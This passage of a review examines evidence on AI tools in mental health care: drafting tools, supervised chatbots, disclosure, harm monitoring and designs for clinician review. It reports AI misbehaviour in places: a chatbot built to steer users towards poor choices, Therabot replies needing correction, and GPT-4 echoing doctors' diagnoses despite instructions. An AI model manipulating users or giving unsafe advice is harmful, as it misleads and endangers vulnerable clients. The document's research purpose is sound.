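Sharma, Lin and colleagues concluded that helpers did not rely too much on HAILEY. Of the 116 helpers whose habits they could classify, only three asked for suggestions every time and always used them, while 26 never asked. Those 26 wrote the least empathic replies, with an average score of 1.13. The researchers think HAILEY could have helped them. But these helpers scored well below those who had no access to HAILEY, so they were probably making less effort anyway.

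How often people accept suggestions doesn't show whether they accept bad ones, and the researchers planted no errors to test this. Helpers flagged 2.9 per cent of HAILEY's feedback as inappropriate or unsafe, mostly because it was irrelevant. The researchers had used a list of phrases to remove posts about suicide and self-harm, but the list missed at least one because its writer had put spaces between the letters of "cut".

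The posts were old and the experiment ran outside TalkLife, so nobody measured whether the posts' writers felt understood or recovered. A therapist might also gain less from such a tool than an untrained volunteer would, since helpers who already found writing easier gained less.

### Feedback for the therapist

Eleos Health makes software that runs in the background of therapy sessions. It transcribes them, shows the therapist how much she used established techniques, graphs the client's questionnaire scores and drafts the session note. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit et al., 2023) tested it with 47 adults at a community clinic in Missouri, most of whom had mild to moderate depression or anxiety. Twenty-three had a therapist who used the software, and 24 had therapy as usual.

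After two months, depression had fallen by 34 per cent with the software and 20 per cent without it. Anxiety had fallen by 29 per cent with it and 8 per cent without it. But only 16 clients in each group provided data on these outcomes, and the two groups' changes did not differ significantly on either measure.

| Average score | Start | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, with software | 9.10 | 7.80 | 6.00 |
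| Depression, usual therapy | 8.38 | 5.89 | 6.70 |
| Anxiety, with software | 8.30 | 6.60 | 5.88 |
| Anxiety, usual therapy | 7.63 | 5.89 | 7.00 |

After one month, the clients in usual therapy were doing better on both measures. Their averages on the two measures that month are identical, and so is the spread of scores, which may be a copying error. Either way, the trial is too small to settle which group did better.

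The therapists also chose which group to join. Six chose the software and eight chose their usual practice. Therapists who want feedback on their technique may differ from their colleagues in other ways that help clients. Two of the researchers worked for Eleos Health, and a third advised it without pay.

Even if the benefit is real, the feature that produced it is hard to identify. Clients whose therapists used the software attended 5.2 sessions on average, compared with 3.1 for the others, so they may have improved because they had more therapy. They may have kept coming because the feedback made the sessions better, because they liked seeing their progress on a graph, or because their therapists were less distracted by paperwork. Therapists with the software submitted their notes after 14 hours on average, and the others after 69.

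A larger trial could separate these explanations by giving some therapists only the feedback and others only the drafted notes. This matters for safety because feedback on technique carries little risk for the client, while a wrong note can mislead the next clinician who reads it. Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues reported the notes' length, grammar and required contents, but not whether the notes matched the sessions.

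### When a psychologist approves the model's feedback

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports the closest comparison so far, a Swedish trial that randomly divided 263 adults with social anxiety into six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy with weekly written feedback on their homework, either from one of 13 therapists or from an AI model. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth waited. A licensed psychologist reviewed all of the model's feedback before it went out, so this was assistive use.

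On a standard questionnaire about social anxiety, average scores fell from about 40 to about 28 with the model's feedback and to about 26 with the therapists'. The researchers found no measurable difference between the two in symptoms, adverse effects or the strength of the relationship participants felt with whoever was writing to them. Some participants who received the model's feedback replied that nobody had ever understood them so well.

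That doesn't yet show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. A two-point difference could be due to chance or to a small real advantage for therapists, and the researchers plan a larger study to find out. The university's account also gives no score for the people who had no feedback. If they improved just as much, most of the improvement came from the course itself, and it hardly mattered who wrote the comments.

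The psychologist found no need to change any of the model's feedback, so participants read what they would have read if nobody had reviewed it. The drafts may have been good, since commenting on homework in a fixed course is a fairly narrow task. The psychologist may also have missed some faults, as most of the doctors did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

A perfect record over nine weeks cannot rule out rare errors. If the six groups were of equal size and everyone received nine comments, the psychologist would have approved roughly 800 drafts. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 270 when no errors turn up in 800 drafts. At that rate, a service that sent 50,000 such comments a year could send almost 190 that needed correction. Per Carlbring, who led the study, stresses that it did not test AI working on its own.

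### How staff supervised Therabot

Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, talks to clients directly. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of it with 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot on their phones and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

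According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent in users of the chatbot with depression and 31 per cent in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent in users at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. But the percentages are changes from users' own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have come with time.

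Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so it can't confirm this. Users spent about six hours with Therabot while the control group got nothing, so some of the benefit may have come simply from getting attention. Heinz and colleagues want a trial that compares Therabot with an equal amount of in-person therapy.

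MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages in the trial. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Clinicians contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. Participants had already received the faulty replies by then, so those 13 corrections would not count towards a catch rate.

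Users sent about 26,000 messages in all, so staff made one correction for every 2,000 messages. The share of users affected was higher, because each person sent many messages. If each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that staff had to correct.

The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, not for the same chatbot on its own. Twenty-eight contacts with staff probably had little effect on the average improvement of 106 people, so the chatbot might well still improve symptoms without them. But its safety record could depend heavily on those contacts. If a man with depression tells Therabot at night that he wants to die, and a clinician then calls him, nobody can know what would have happened without the call.

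The researchers make the same distinction. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said the team had to be ready to intervene, possibly right away. Jacobson said the results do not validate commercial therapy apps, most of which probably have no trained researchers watching the conversations. Valley News (2026) reported that in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies. Heinz told the newspaper that some users had been disappointed when the trial ended, and that his team now includes a formal hand-off at the end of each study.

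### Chatbots with people on call

Other trials have relied on software to decide when a person should look. The largest tested Kai, a commercial chatbot, with 995 distressed university students in Israel. Anat Shoshani of Reichman University led the trial, which randomly assigned students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms*, 2026). According to the news release on EurekAlert!, Kai alerts a human support team, on call day and night, when it detects signs of acute distress or risk.

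ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that students who used Kai ended up 2.17 points less anxious than those in group therapy and 2.15 points less anxious than those on the waiting list. The two differences are almost identical, so group therapy did no better against anxiety than waiting did. Kai's advantage over group therapy therefore shows little more than its advantage over the waiting list. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, describes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

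Two smaller studies show what on-call supervision involves. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 per cent of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided nobody needed a call. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* combined group therapy for students with a chatbot that their therapists could monitor, and the software raised no alerts about harmful content. That could mean that nothing went wrong or that the software missed a problem. Reading everything, as Jacobson did, removes some of that doubt but takes far more time.

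Pooled results are less impressive than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups, which is a small effect, and a stricter calculation could not rule out zero effect. The difference for anxiety was even smaller and could be due to chance. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

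A chatbot built for therapy may not do better than a general one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences were not statistically significant. The trial was a small pilot, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

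### When clients learn who wrote the words

When a therapist sends a message that a model drafted, the client may assume that the therapist wrote it. This raises a question of honesty that a clearly labelled chatbot such as Therabot avoids, because its users know that the replies come from a program.

The best-known case is Koko, an online peer-support service. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, to support about 4,000 people. Helpers could ask the model for a reply and then edit, send or reject it. Recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times halved to well under a minute, according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). At that speed, helpers can't have had much time to check a draft. Despite the high ratings,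 "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote.

The Koko test is weak evidence that empathy from a machine fails once the recipient knows about it, though people often cite it as proof. Morris had no official data to share, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Recipients also saw a notice that the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", so they seem to have known something about the model's part when they gave their high ratings. Morris later told Gizmodo that the company stopped the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile", which may describe the team's reaction more than the recipients'.

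Controlled studies find that people judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, reports an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain with 84 graduate students of clinical psychology in India. The students read three excerpts from real therapy and three from a version of ChatGPT. They rated the model's excerpts as more empathic, professional and correct when they didn't know the source. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred the excerpts they believed a human had written. When they knew the true sources, they preferred the real therapists. However, these were trainees judging six short texts, and they may have had professional reasons to favour human therapists.

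Members of the public also seem drawn to language models' answers. In Wang, Keedy and colleagues' *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 150 users and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to real questions from an online forum. Both groups found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than those written by therapists. Yet 74 per cent of participants said they would rather turn to a human therapist if they needed help. The researchers had checked beforehand that no answer contained harmful content, so the ratings provide little evidence about safety.

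Preferring a human therapist doesn't necessarily make treatment less effective. In the Swedish trial, about three in four participants expected to improve more with a human therapist. The researchers told half of those who received feedback the truth about its source and misled the other half. Participants' beliefs about the source made no measurable difference to their symptoms. When they had to guess the source at the end, most leaned towards AI, including many who had been writing to a therapist.

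Those participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, and only about one in five wanted to know afterwards who had written to them. A client who finds out by accident has not agreed to this. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* retells reporting by MIT Technology Review on therapists who had used ChatGPT without telling their clients, in some cases to write emails and messages. "He was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT," one client complained. This complaint is about confidentiality and trust, so it would be just as serious if every suggestion had been excellent.

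Trials of drafted text would miss this kind of harm, because the messages may be warm and accurate even if a client discovers the therapist's undisclosed use of AI and leaves therapy. Telling clients beforehand is sensible, and Illinois already requires it when a therapist uses AI on a recorded session. The Swedish result suggests that disclosure need not make treatment less effective, at least in an online course where clients never meet the person who writes to them.

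### How much harm could these trials detect?

In most chatbot trials, researchers have looked for harm less carefully than for benefit. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, found only two studies with a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none that defined the term. Without a definition, counts of adverse events are unreliable. *Breaking Barriers* cites the Therabot trial as having had no adverse events, although staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Both can be true if suicidal thoughts in a person with depression don't count as an adverse event, but then a trial that did count them would look more dangerous just because it was more thorough.

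A recent trial, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, shows a better way to monitor health problems. Participants reported any health problem, whether or not they thought the app had caused it, and clinical researchers read the reports every week. About 37 per cent of the 322 people with the app reported a problem, compared with 38 per cent of the 209 in the control group. Without the control group, the 37 per cent could have been mistaken for harm caused by the app.

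No one in that trial had a serious adverse event, but with 322 people, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 100. If 1 per cent of clients came to serious harm with a supervised chatbot and 0.5 per cent did when a clinician approved every message, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial of Kai, with 995 students in three groups, was much too small for this. In the Eleos trial, one client in usual therapy went into hospital and none with the software did, but one event is too few to compare the groups.

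Reports of suicides and delusions after long use of unsupervised chatbots can't establish how common these harms are, because they come largely from the news media, which cannot show how many people used the same products without harm. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a review of 119 papers in *npj Digital Medicine* listed 22 types of harm but found it unclear how often problems such as invented information occur or how they affect users.

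The trials therefore don't show which of the two uses is safer. In one online course for social anxiety, feedback from a model, approved by a psychologist, caused no measurable increase in adverse effects. A chatbot can reduce symptoms while staff read its conversations and step in. Neither finding can safely be extended to people with psychosis, mania or an acute risk of suicide, because the trials mostly recruited volunteers with milder problems or a few specific conditions.

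Whether assistive use is safer than a supervised chatbot depends on how well clinicians catch errors, and the experiments on drafted messages give little reason for confidence that they catch them well. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model to two groups of clients. In one group, a clinician would approve each message before it was sent. In the other, a clinician would read the conversation live and interrupt when necessary. Researchers would then count the serious harms, the faulty messages that reached clients, and the hours clinicians spent in each group.

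## Which ways of arranging the review work best?

A service can decide when its clinicians see a draft, what they see with it, how they are trained and how their work is checked. Suppose that late in a session about his divorce, a client tells his therapist that some nights he wants to die, then returns to the custody hearing. An AI scribe's draft summary covers his sleep, low mood, the hearing and his homework but leaves out the remark. The therapist opens the draft that evening, after five more sessions.

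Every sentence in the draft is true, so she can find the omission only by comparing the draft with the session or a separate account of it.

### Who judges first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared two orders in which doctors and a language model could work on a case. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour for up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to discuss each case with the doctor as well as answer it.

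In the AI-first order, the doctor pasted in the case and saw the program's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing an answer. In the AI-second order, the doctor wrote an answer using ordinary reference sources, pasted in the case and the answer, and then had to keep or revise the answer. In both orders, the program could produce a table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with its own, showing where they agreed and criticising each diagnosis.

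Doctors averaged 75 per cent with ordinary sources alone, 82 per cent when they saw the program's answer second, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The program alone scored 87 per cent. The gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, the group that saw the program's answer first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

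This is weaker evidence against committing first than it seems. The program did better than the doctors, so relying on it usually helped. The researchers didn't plant errors to test what happened when it was wrong, so the trial can't show which order lets more errors through. Committing first did not fully protect the doctors either. After they saw the program's answer, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

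Committing first took an average of 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for the AI-first order. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds on each of 25 weekly sessions would take a therapist about 38 minutes a week.

The order also affected the program's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the program answered second, and 3 per cent when it answered first. This happened even though the researchers had told the program to disregard the doctor's answer. A service can avoid the problem by having the program finish its work before it receives the clinician's opinion.

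The therapist with the incomplete summary would commit first by writing a line about risk from memory before opening the draft. If she writes that the client spoke of wanting to die, a table like the one in the trial should show that the draft doesn't mention it. If she has forgotten the remark, both accounts leave it out and their agreement will falsely reassure her. She is more likely to remember it if she writes the line straight after the session. The scribe should also finish its draft before it receives her line, because a model that has read "no concerns about risk" may be more likely to leave out a remark that contradicts it.

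### Making the clinician stop and think

Committing first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a person's quick judgement so that she reasons more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. An AI program might make the user wait for its explanation, or ask her why its suggestion could be wrong.

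Forcing people to think before they accept an AI's advice can make them less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which this happened, with no clear overall gain. People also find the stricter versions harder to use.

A recent experiment found no significant benefit from forcing. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. Without a warning, people followed its recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, not significantly better than with no warning. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest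 benefit, and choosing a hotel is very different from reviewing a clinical note. But *AI Watchdog* also cites earlier research in which forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

The extra step can also be attached to the wrong choice. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated 480,000 decisions about depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, using data from 276 clinical interviews. Simulated psychologists could accept the AI's rating, change it or defer the decision. Accepting took one click. When overriding the AI required an additional confirmation, acceptance rose by 22.9 percentage points.

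Cenacchi and colleagues describe the confirmation as a guardrail that improves safety. However, their program turned an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist's inclination to override fell below a set level, so acceptance could only rise. Higher acceptance also doesn't improve safety when the AI is wrong. They add that the confirmation took little time, since nearly all decisions took less than 150 milliseconds, but no human psychologist decides that fast. They do warn against mistaking simulation results for clinical benefits. If an extra click affects real psychologists similarly, a service that wants them to catch errors should require the click for approval.

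A checkbox labelled "Have you checked this summary?" would do little for the therapist, who could read the draft, find nothing wrong and tick the box. A question about whether the client mentioned suicide would help only if she based her answer on the session rather than the draft.

*Who Does What?* mentions designs in which people read and highlight before they work with the model's text. If the therapist had to read the session transcript first, she would almost certainly find the remark. But a 50-minute session might fill 7,000 words and take half an hour to read, which is longer than most notes take to write. Searching the transcript for words such as "die" and "suicide" takes seconds and would find this remark, though it would miss a client who said he hoped not to wake up.

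### Explanations and shown confidence

An explanation should let a clinician see where a model went wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the explanation matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without a model. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

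| What the radiologist saw | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no model | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the results depend on whether the model's explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their figures only partly support that, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis.

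Some of the advantage probably came from the model itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where the format made no difference to whether the model was right, radiologists scored 94 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, 96 per cent with the list and 90 per cent with the single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, although this restriction also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

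The stronger finding is that radiologists often followed the top diagnosis on a list when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors may take five named options for a complete set and stop looking for a sixth, although considering several diagnoses is supposed to keep them from settling on one too early. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, bad advice also did the most damage when it came with a short, simple list of reasons. An explanation that is easy to read can make a wrong answer more convincing because readers feel they have checked the answer when they may only have understood the explanation.

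A session summary can also seem complete when it isn't. If the draft has headings for mood, sleep, family and homework, with something sensible under each, the therapist may not notice that there is none for risk. Links from each sentence to the recording would help her find an invented statement, but not a remark about risk that the draft left out. A "Risk" heading that the program left blank for her to fill in would be more useful.

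Programs can also show how confident they are. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors, combines a reminder of the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such signals take almost no time to read, but they help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often sound certain and can't yet express uncertainty reliably. Every sentence in the therapist's summary might deserve high confidence, since each one is true.

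### What training achieves alone

Training takes time once, while most other designs add time to every draft. Doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still followed wrong advice after training, but all of them had the training, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

Warnings seem to have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments set in a medical context and found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. In a pilot exercise reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. They were more accurate after using it, but the lecture may not have contributed to the improvement.

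A course could teach the therapist that scribes leave things out more often than they make things up. That would give her a reason to look beyond the draft, but she would still need a recording, a transcript or her own notes to check it against.

### Checking the reviewer

A service can also measure how well its clinicians review, most informatively by auditing a sample of their work. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of doctors audited 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model in the record system advised clinicians. The model's guidance followed local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases, but the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records (7.8 per cent).

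Sixty-seven of those 115 recommendations appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out only about 42 per cent. That is somewhat better than the doctors did with faulty drafted messages, and these were real consultations. The tool also prevented harm. In 118 cases, clinicians used it to completely remove a risk in their own initial notes. A service can therefore use an audit to find both what its reviewers miss and what the tool adds. The Kenyan study did not test whether auditing makes clinicians more careful afterwards.

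An auditor who reads only the therapist's approved summary will miss the same omission she did, so he has to compare the summary with the recording or transcript. He also has to pick the right session. If 1 summary in 200 leaves out a remark about suicide, a random sample of 50 will contain no such summary about 78 per cent of the time. Sampling more heavily from clients with depression or earlier suicide attempts would improve the odds. Even then, the audit may come weeks later, when it will help future clients more than this one.

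Counting how many drafts clinicians approve unchanged takes much less work, because software can do it. The Kenyan clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62 per cent of cases. From that figure alone, we can't tell whether a clinician read the model's advice carefully and agreed with it or didn't read it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a draft people change, which gives more detail. But an edited draft can still contain the error, and a therapist who corrected only the spelling of the ex-wife's name would appear to have reviewed the summary.

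Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that counts of accepted and rejected recommendations miss some of the ways clinicians use them. A clinician may reject a recommendation but order a test because of it, or adopt only part of it. These counts are best used to find extreme cases, such as someone who approves 200 notes in a row, each within seconds of opening it.

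Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. Researchers have used them to test doctors, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend them for controlled studies of how people rely on language models. Routinely testing a service's own staff this way would go beyond that proposal. Planted errors would be safest in practice files, where a missed error could never enter a real client's record. For example, a supervisor could give therapists a recorded role play and a summary of it with a remark about suicide deleted.

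That exercise would show whether a therapist tends to miss omissions, but not whether today's draft contains one. Judging one person would also take many tests. If she caught 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 48 to 86 per cent. If a whole service caught 140 of 200, the range would narrow to between 63 and 76 per cent, which is precise enough to compare ways of working.

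Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when a tool rarely makes mistakes, by giving them more to find. This is plausible, and a service could test it by comparing teams with and without planted errors. However, clinicians who knew about the exercise might take more care with practice files than with real notes.

The other designs depend on therapists having time for them, so a limit on caseload helps even though it does not itself reveal errors. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation particularly when they are busy, which supports setting a limit but doesn't establish what it should be. A service could time careful reviews against the recording and use the result to calculate how many clients each therapist can take. With fewer sessions that day, the therapist might have written her line about risk before the next client arrived.

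### Matching the scrutiny to the task

No service can do all of this for every draft. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who criticized the trial by Qazi and colleagues, propose a framework that sorts tasks by whether the person or the model is more accurate, and by whether the two make different errors. A reviewer adds most when she is good at the task and makes different mistakes from the model. If the model is much more accurate and both tend to make the same mistakes, her review may only cause delay, or make the result worse.

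According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues that where AI alone is consistently more accurate than doctors alone, it is also more accurate than the two together. However, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that combining one doctor's list of diagnoses with one model's gave better results than either list alone, even though most of the models outperformed the average doctor. The doctors and models made different errors, but their correct diagnoses tended to match.

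These findings are compatible because the collectives combined the doctor's judgement with the model's, whereas a doctor who reviews a model's answer can abandon her own correct judgement or overrule a correct answer from the model. When doctors and the model make different errors, it is therefore better to collect their judgements separately and then compare them.

In a session note, the therapist and the scribe are likely to make different errors. She may forget ordinary details, but she is more likely to remember something alarming that the scribe left out. She should write her own short account of risk after the session and check the recording wherever her account differs from the draft. She can read the rest of the note more quickly. This would probably take a minute or two for most sessions, and it would reveal an alarming remark missing from the draft if she remembered the remark.

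For treatment suggestions, whether the clinician or the model is more accurate depends on the question. A strong model may know more about drug interactions, while the clinician usually knows more about what the client has tried and will accept. It therefore makes sense for the clinician to draft the plan and the model to check it for problems. But their errors will overlap if the model relies on the clinician's account of the case. If it plans next week's session from a summary that misses a safety concern, it may recommend homework for low mood and never mention safety. The plan will match the summary, so the clinician will find the error only if she goes back to the session.

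In suicide risk assessment, a statistical model may be more accurate than a clinician on average, but missing a client at risk is usually far worse than fully assessing one who turns out to be safe. A sensible rule is that either the clinician or the program can trigger a fuller assessment, and neither can cancel the other's warning.

Suppose a clinician and a language model each screen clients, and a flag from either leads to an assessment. If each misses 30 of every 100 clients at risk, both miss about 9 when their misses are unrelated, but all 30 when they miss the same people. The rule also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 of every 100 clients who are not at risk, and these errors are also unrelated, about 19 will get an assessment they don't need. At half an hour per assessment, that takes almost ten hours of clinicians' time.

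In the therapist's case, the scribe left the remark out of the summary, so a risk program has to work from the transcript to catch it. Illinois's ban on using AI to detect mental states may prohibit that. If it does, the only account separate from the scribe's is the line about risk that the therapist writes before she sees the draft.

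## What does an assistive-only rule do for people without a clinician?

A therapist who writes her own risk assessment before reading the model's draft protects her clients, but a person without a therapist has nobody to do this. For people outside care, an assistive-only rule affects only which products companies and services may offer them, and they can still use ChatGPT.

### How many people go without?

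The Public's Radio reports that, by some estimates, the United States has one mental health clinician for every 340 people, or about 294 per 100,000. That is more than 20 times the figure Badawi and colleagues gave for the median country, though the two counts may not cover the same professions. Kenya has roughly 100 psychiatrists for more than 50 million people, a shortage that *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* links to rising use of chatbots in Africa.

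The American average is one clinician for every 340 people. Suppose one in five of them wants treatment in a given year, and the clinician holds 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks. Each of those 68 people could then have about 17 sessions. Many people still go without treatment, partly because they can't pay or can't find a clinician who will take them.

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. Among those who had used AI for physical or mental health information, 19 per cent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Another 18 per cent had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, and among users under 30 the figure was 38 per cent. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30 against 14 per cent). In Britain, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots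 for mental health support*, from the charity Mental Health UK, describes chatbots as filling gaps left by overstretched services, and the policy brief on "de facto" providers attributes their use to long waiting times.

Harper (2025) gives the highest estimate of unmet need, writing in *Clinical AI for Patients* that two-thirds of people who need mental health care cannot get it. He cites no source, and he runs Limbic, which sells AI for mental health care.

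### How many use chatbots for support?

Estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health support range from 3 to 70 per cent. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, combined surveys from several countries and put the share at about 27 per cent. They warn that the surveys define mental health support differently or not at all. The low figure seems to come from Anthropic, which classed 2.9 per cent of conversations with its Claude chatbot as emotional. That is a share of conversations, not users. If every user asked Claude for help with work 97 times and with grief three times, the share would be 3 per cent even though all of them had sought emotional support.

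Poll results also depend on who answers. Polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19 per cent, and those that did not averaged 36 per cent. Bodner and colleagues note that bots may produce a large share of the answers to some online surveys.

The most useful recent American figures come from KFF, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), and *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* covers younger people.

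| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | US adults, February to March 2026 | Sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, October 2025 | Use AI for mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
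| *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure* | US adolescents and young adults | Ever used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |

Ueda and colleagues used the strictest criterion, weekly use, and still got the highest figure. Their respondents came from a commercial online panel and were younger than the adult population, and 70 per cent had ever seen a mental health professional. KFF recruited most of its sample at random, so its 16 per cent is a better national estimate, but it includes people who only looked up a symptom. Nine per cent of adults told KFF that they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, close to Pew's 10 per cent. So about one in ten American adults uses a chatbot for something like support.

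People in distress use generative AI more for mental health support. According to Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, almost half of adult users with severe psychological distress turn to it for this purpose, compared with nearly a third of all adult users. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health, but their odds of being heavy users were 2.4 times as high.

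### What OpenAI reports about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 800 million weekly users would have about 1.2 million such users each week. It also estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group that partly overlaps with the first.

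These figures are rough because a detector that catches most real cases of such a rare behaviour will also flag many harmless conversations. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change the estimates a lot. The figures also include people who were at risk while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused the risk.

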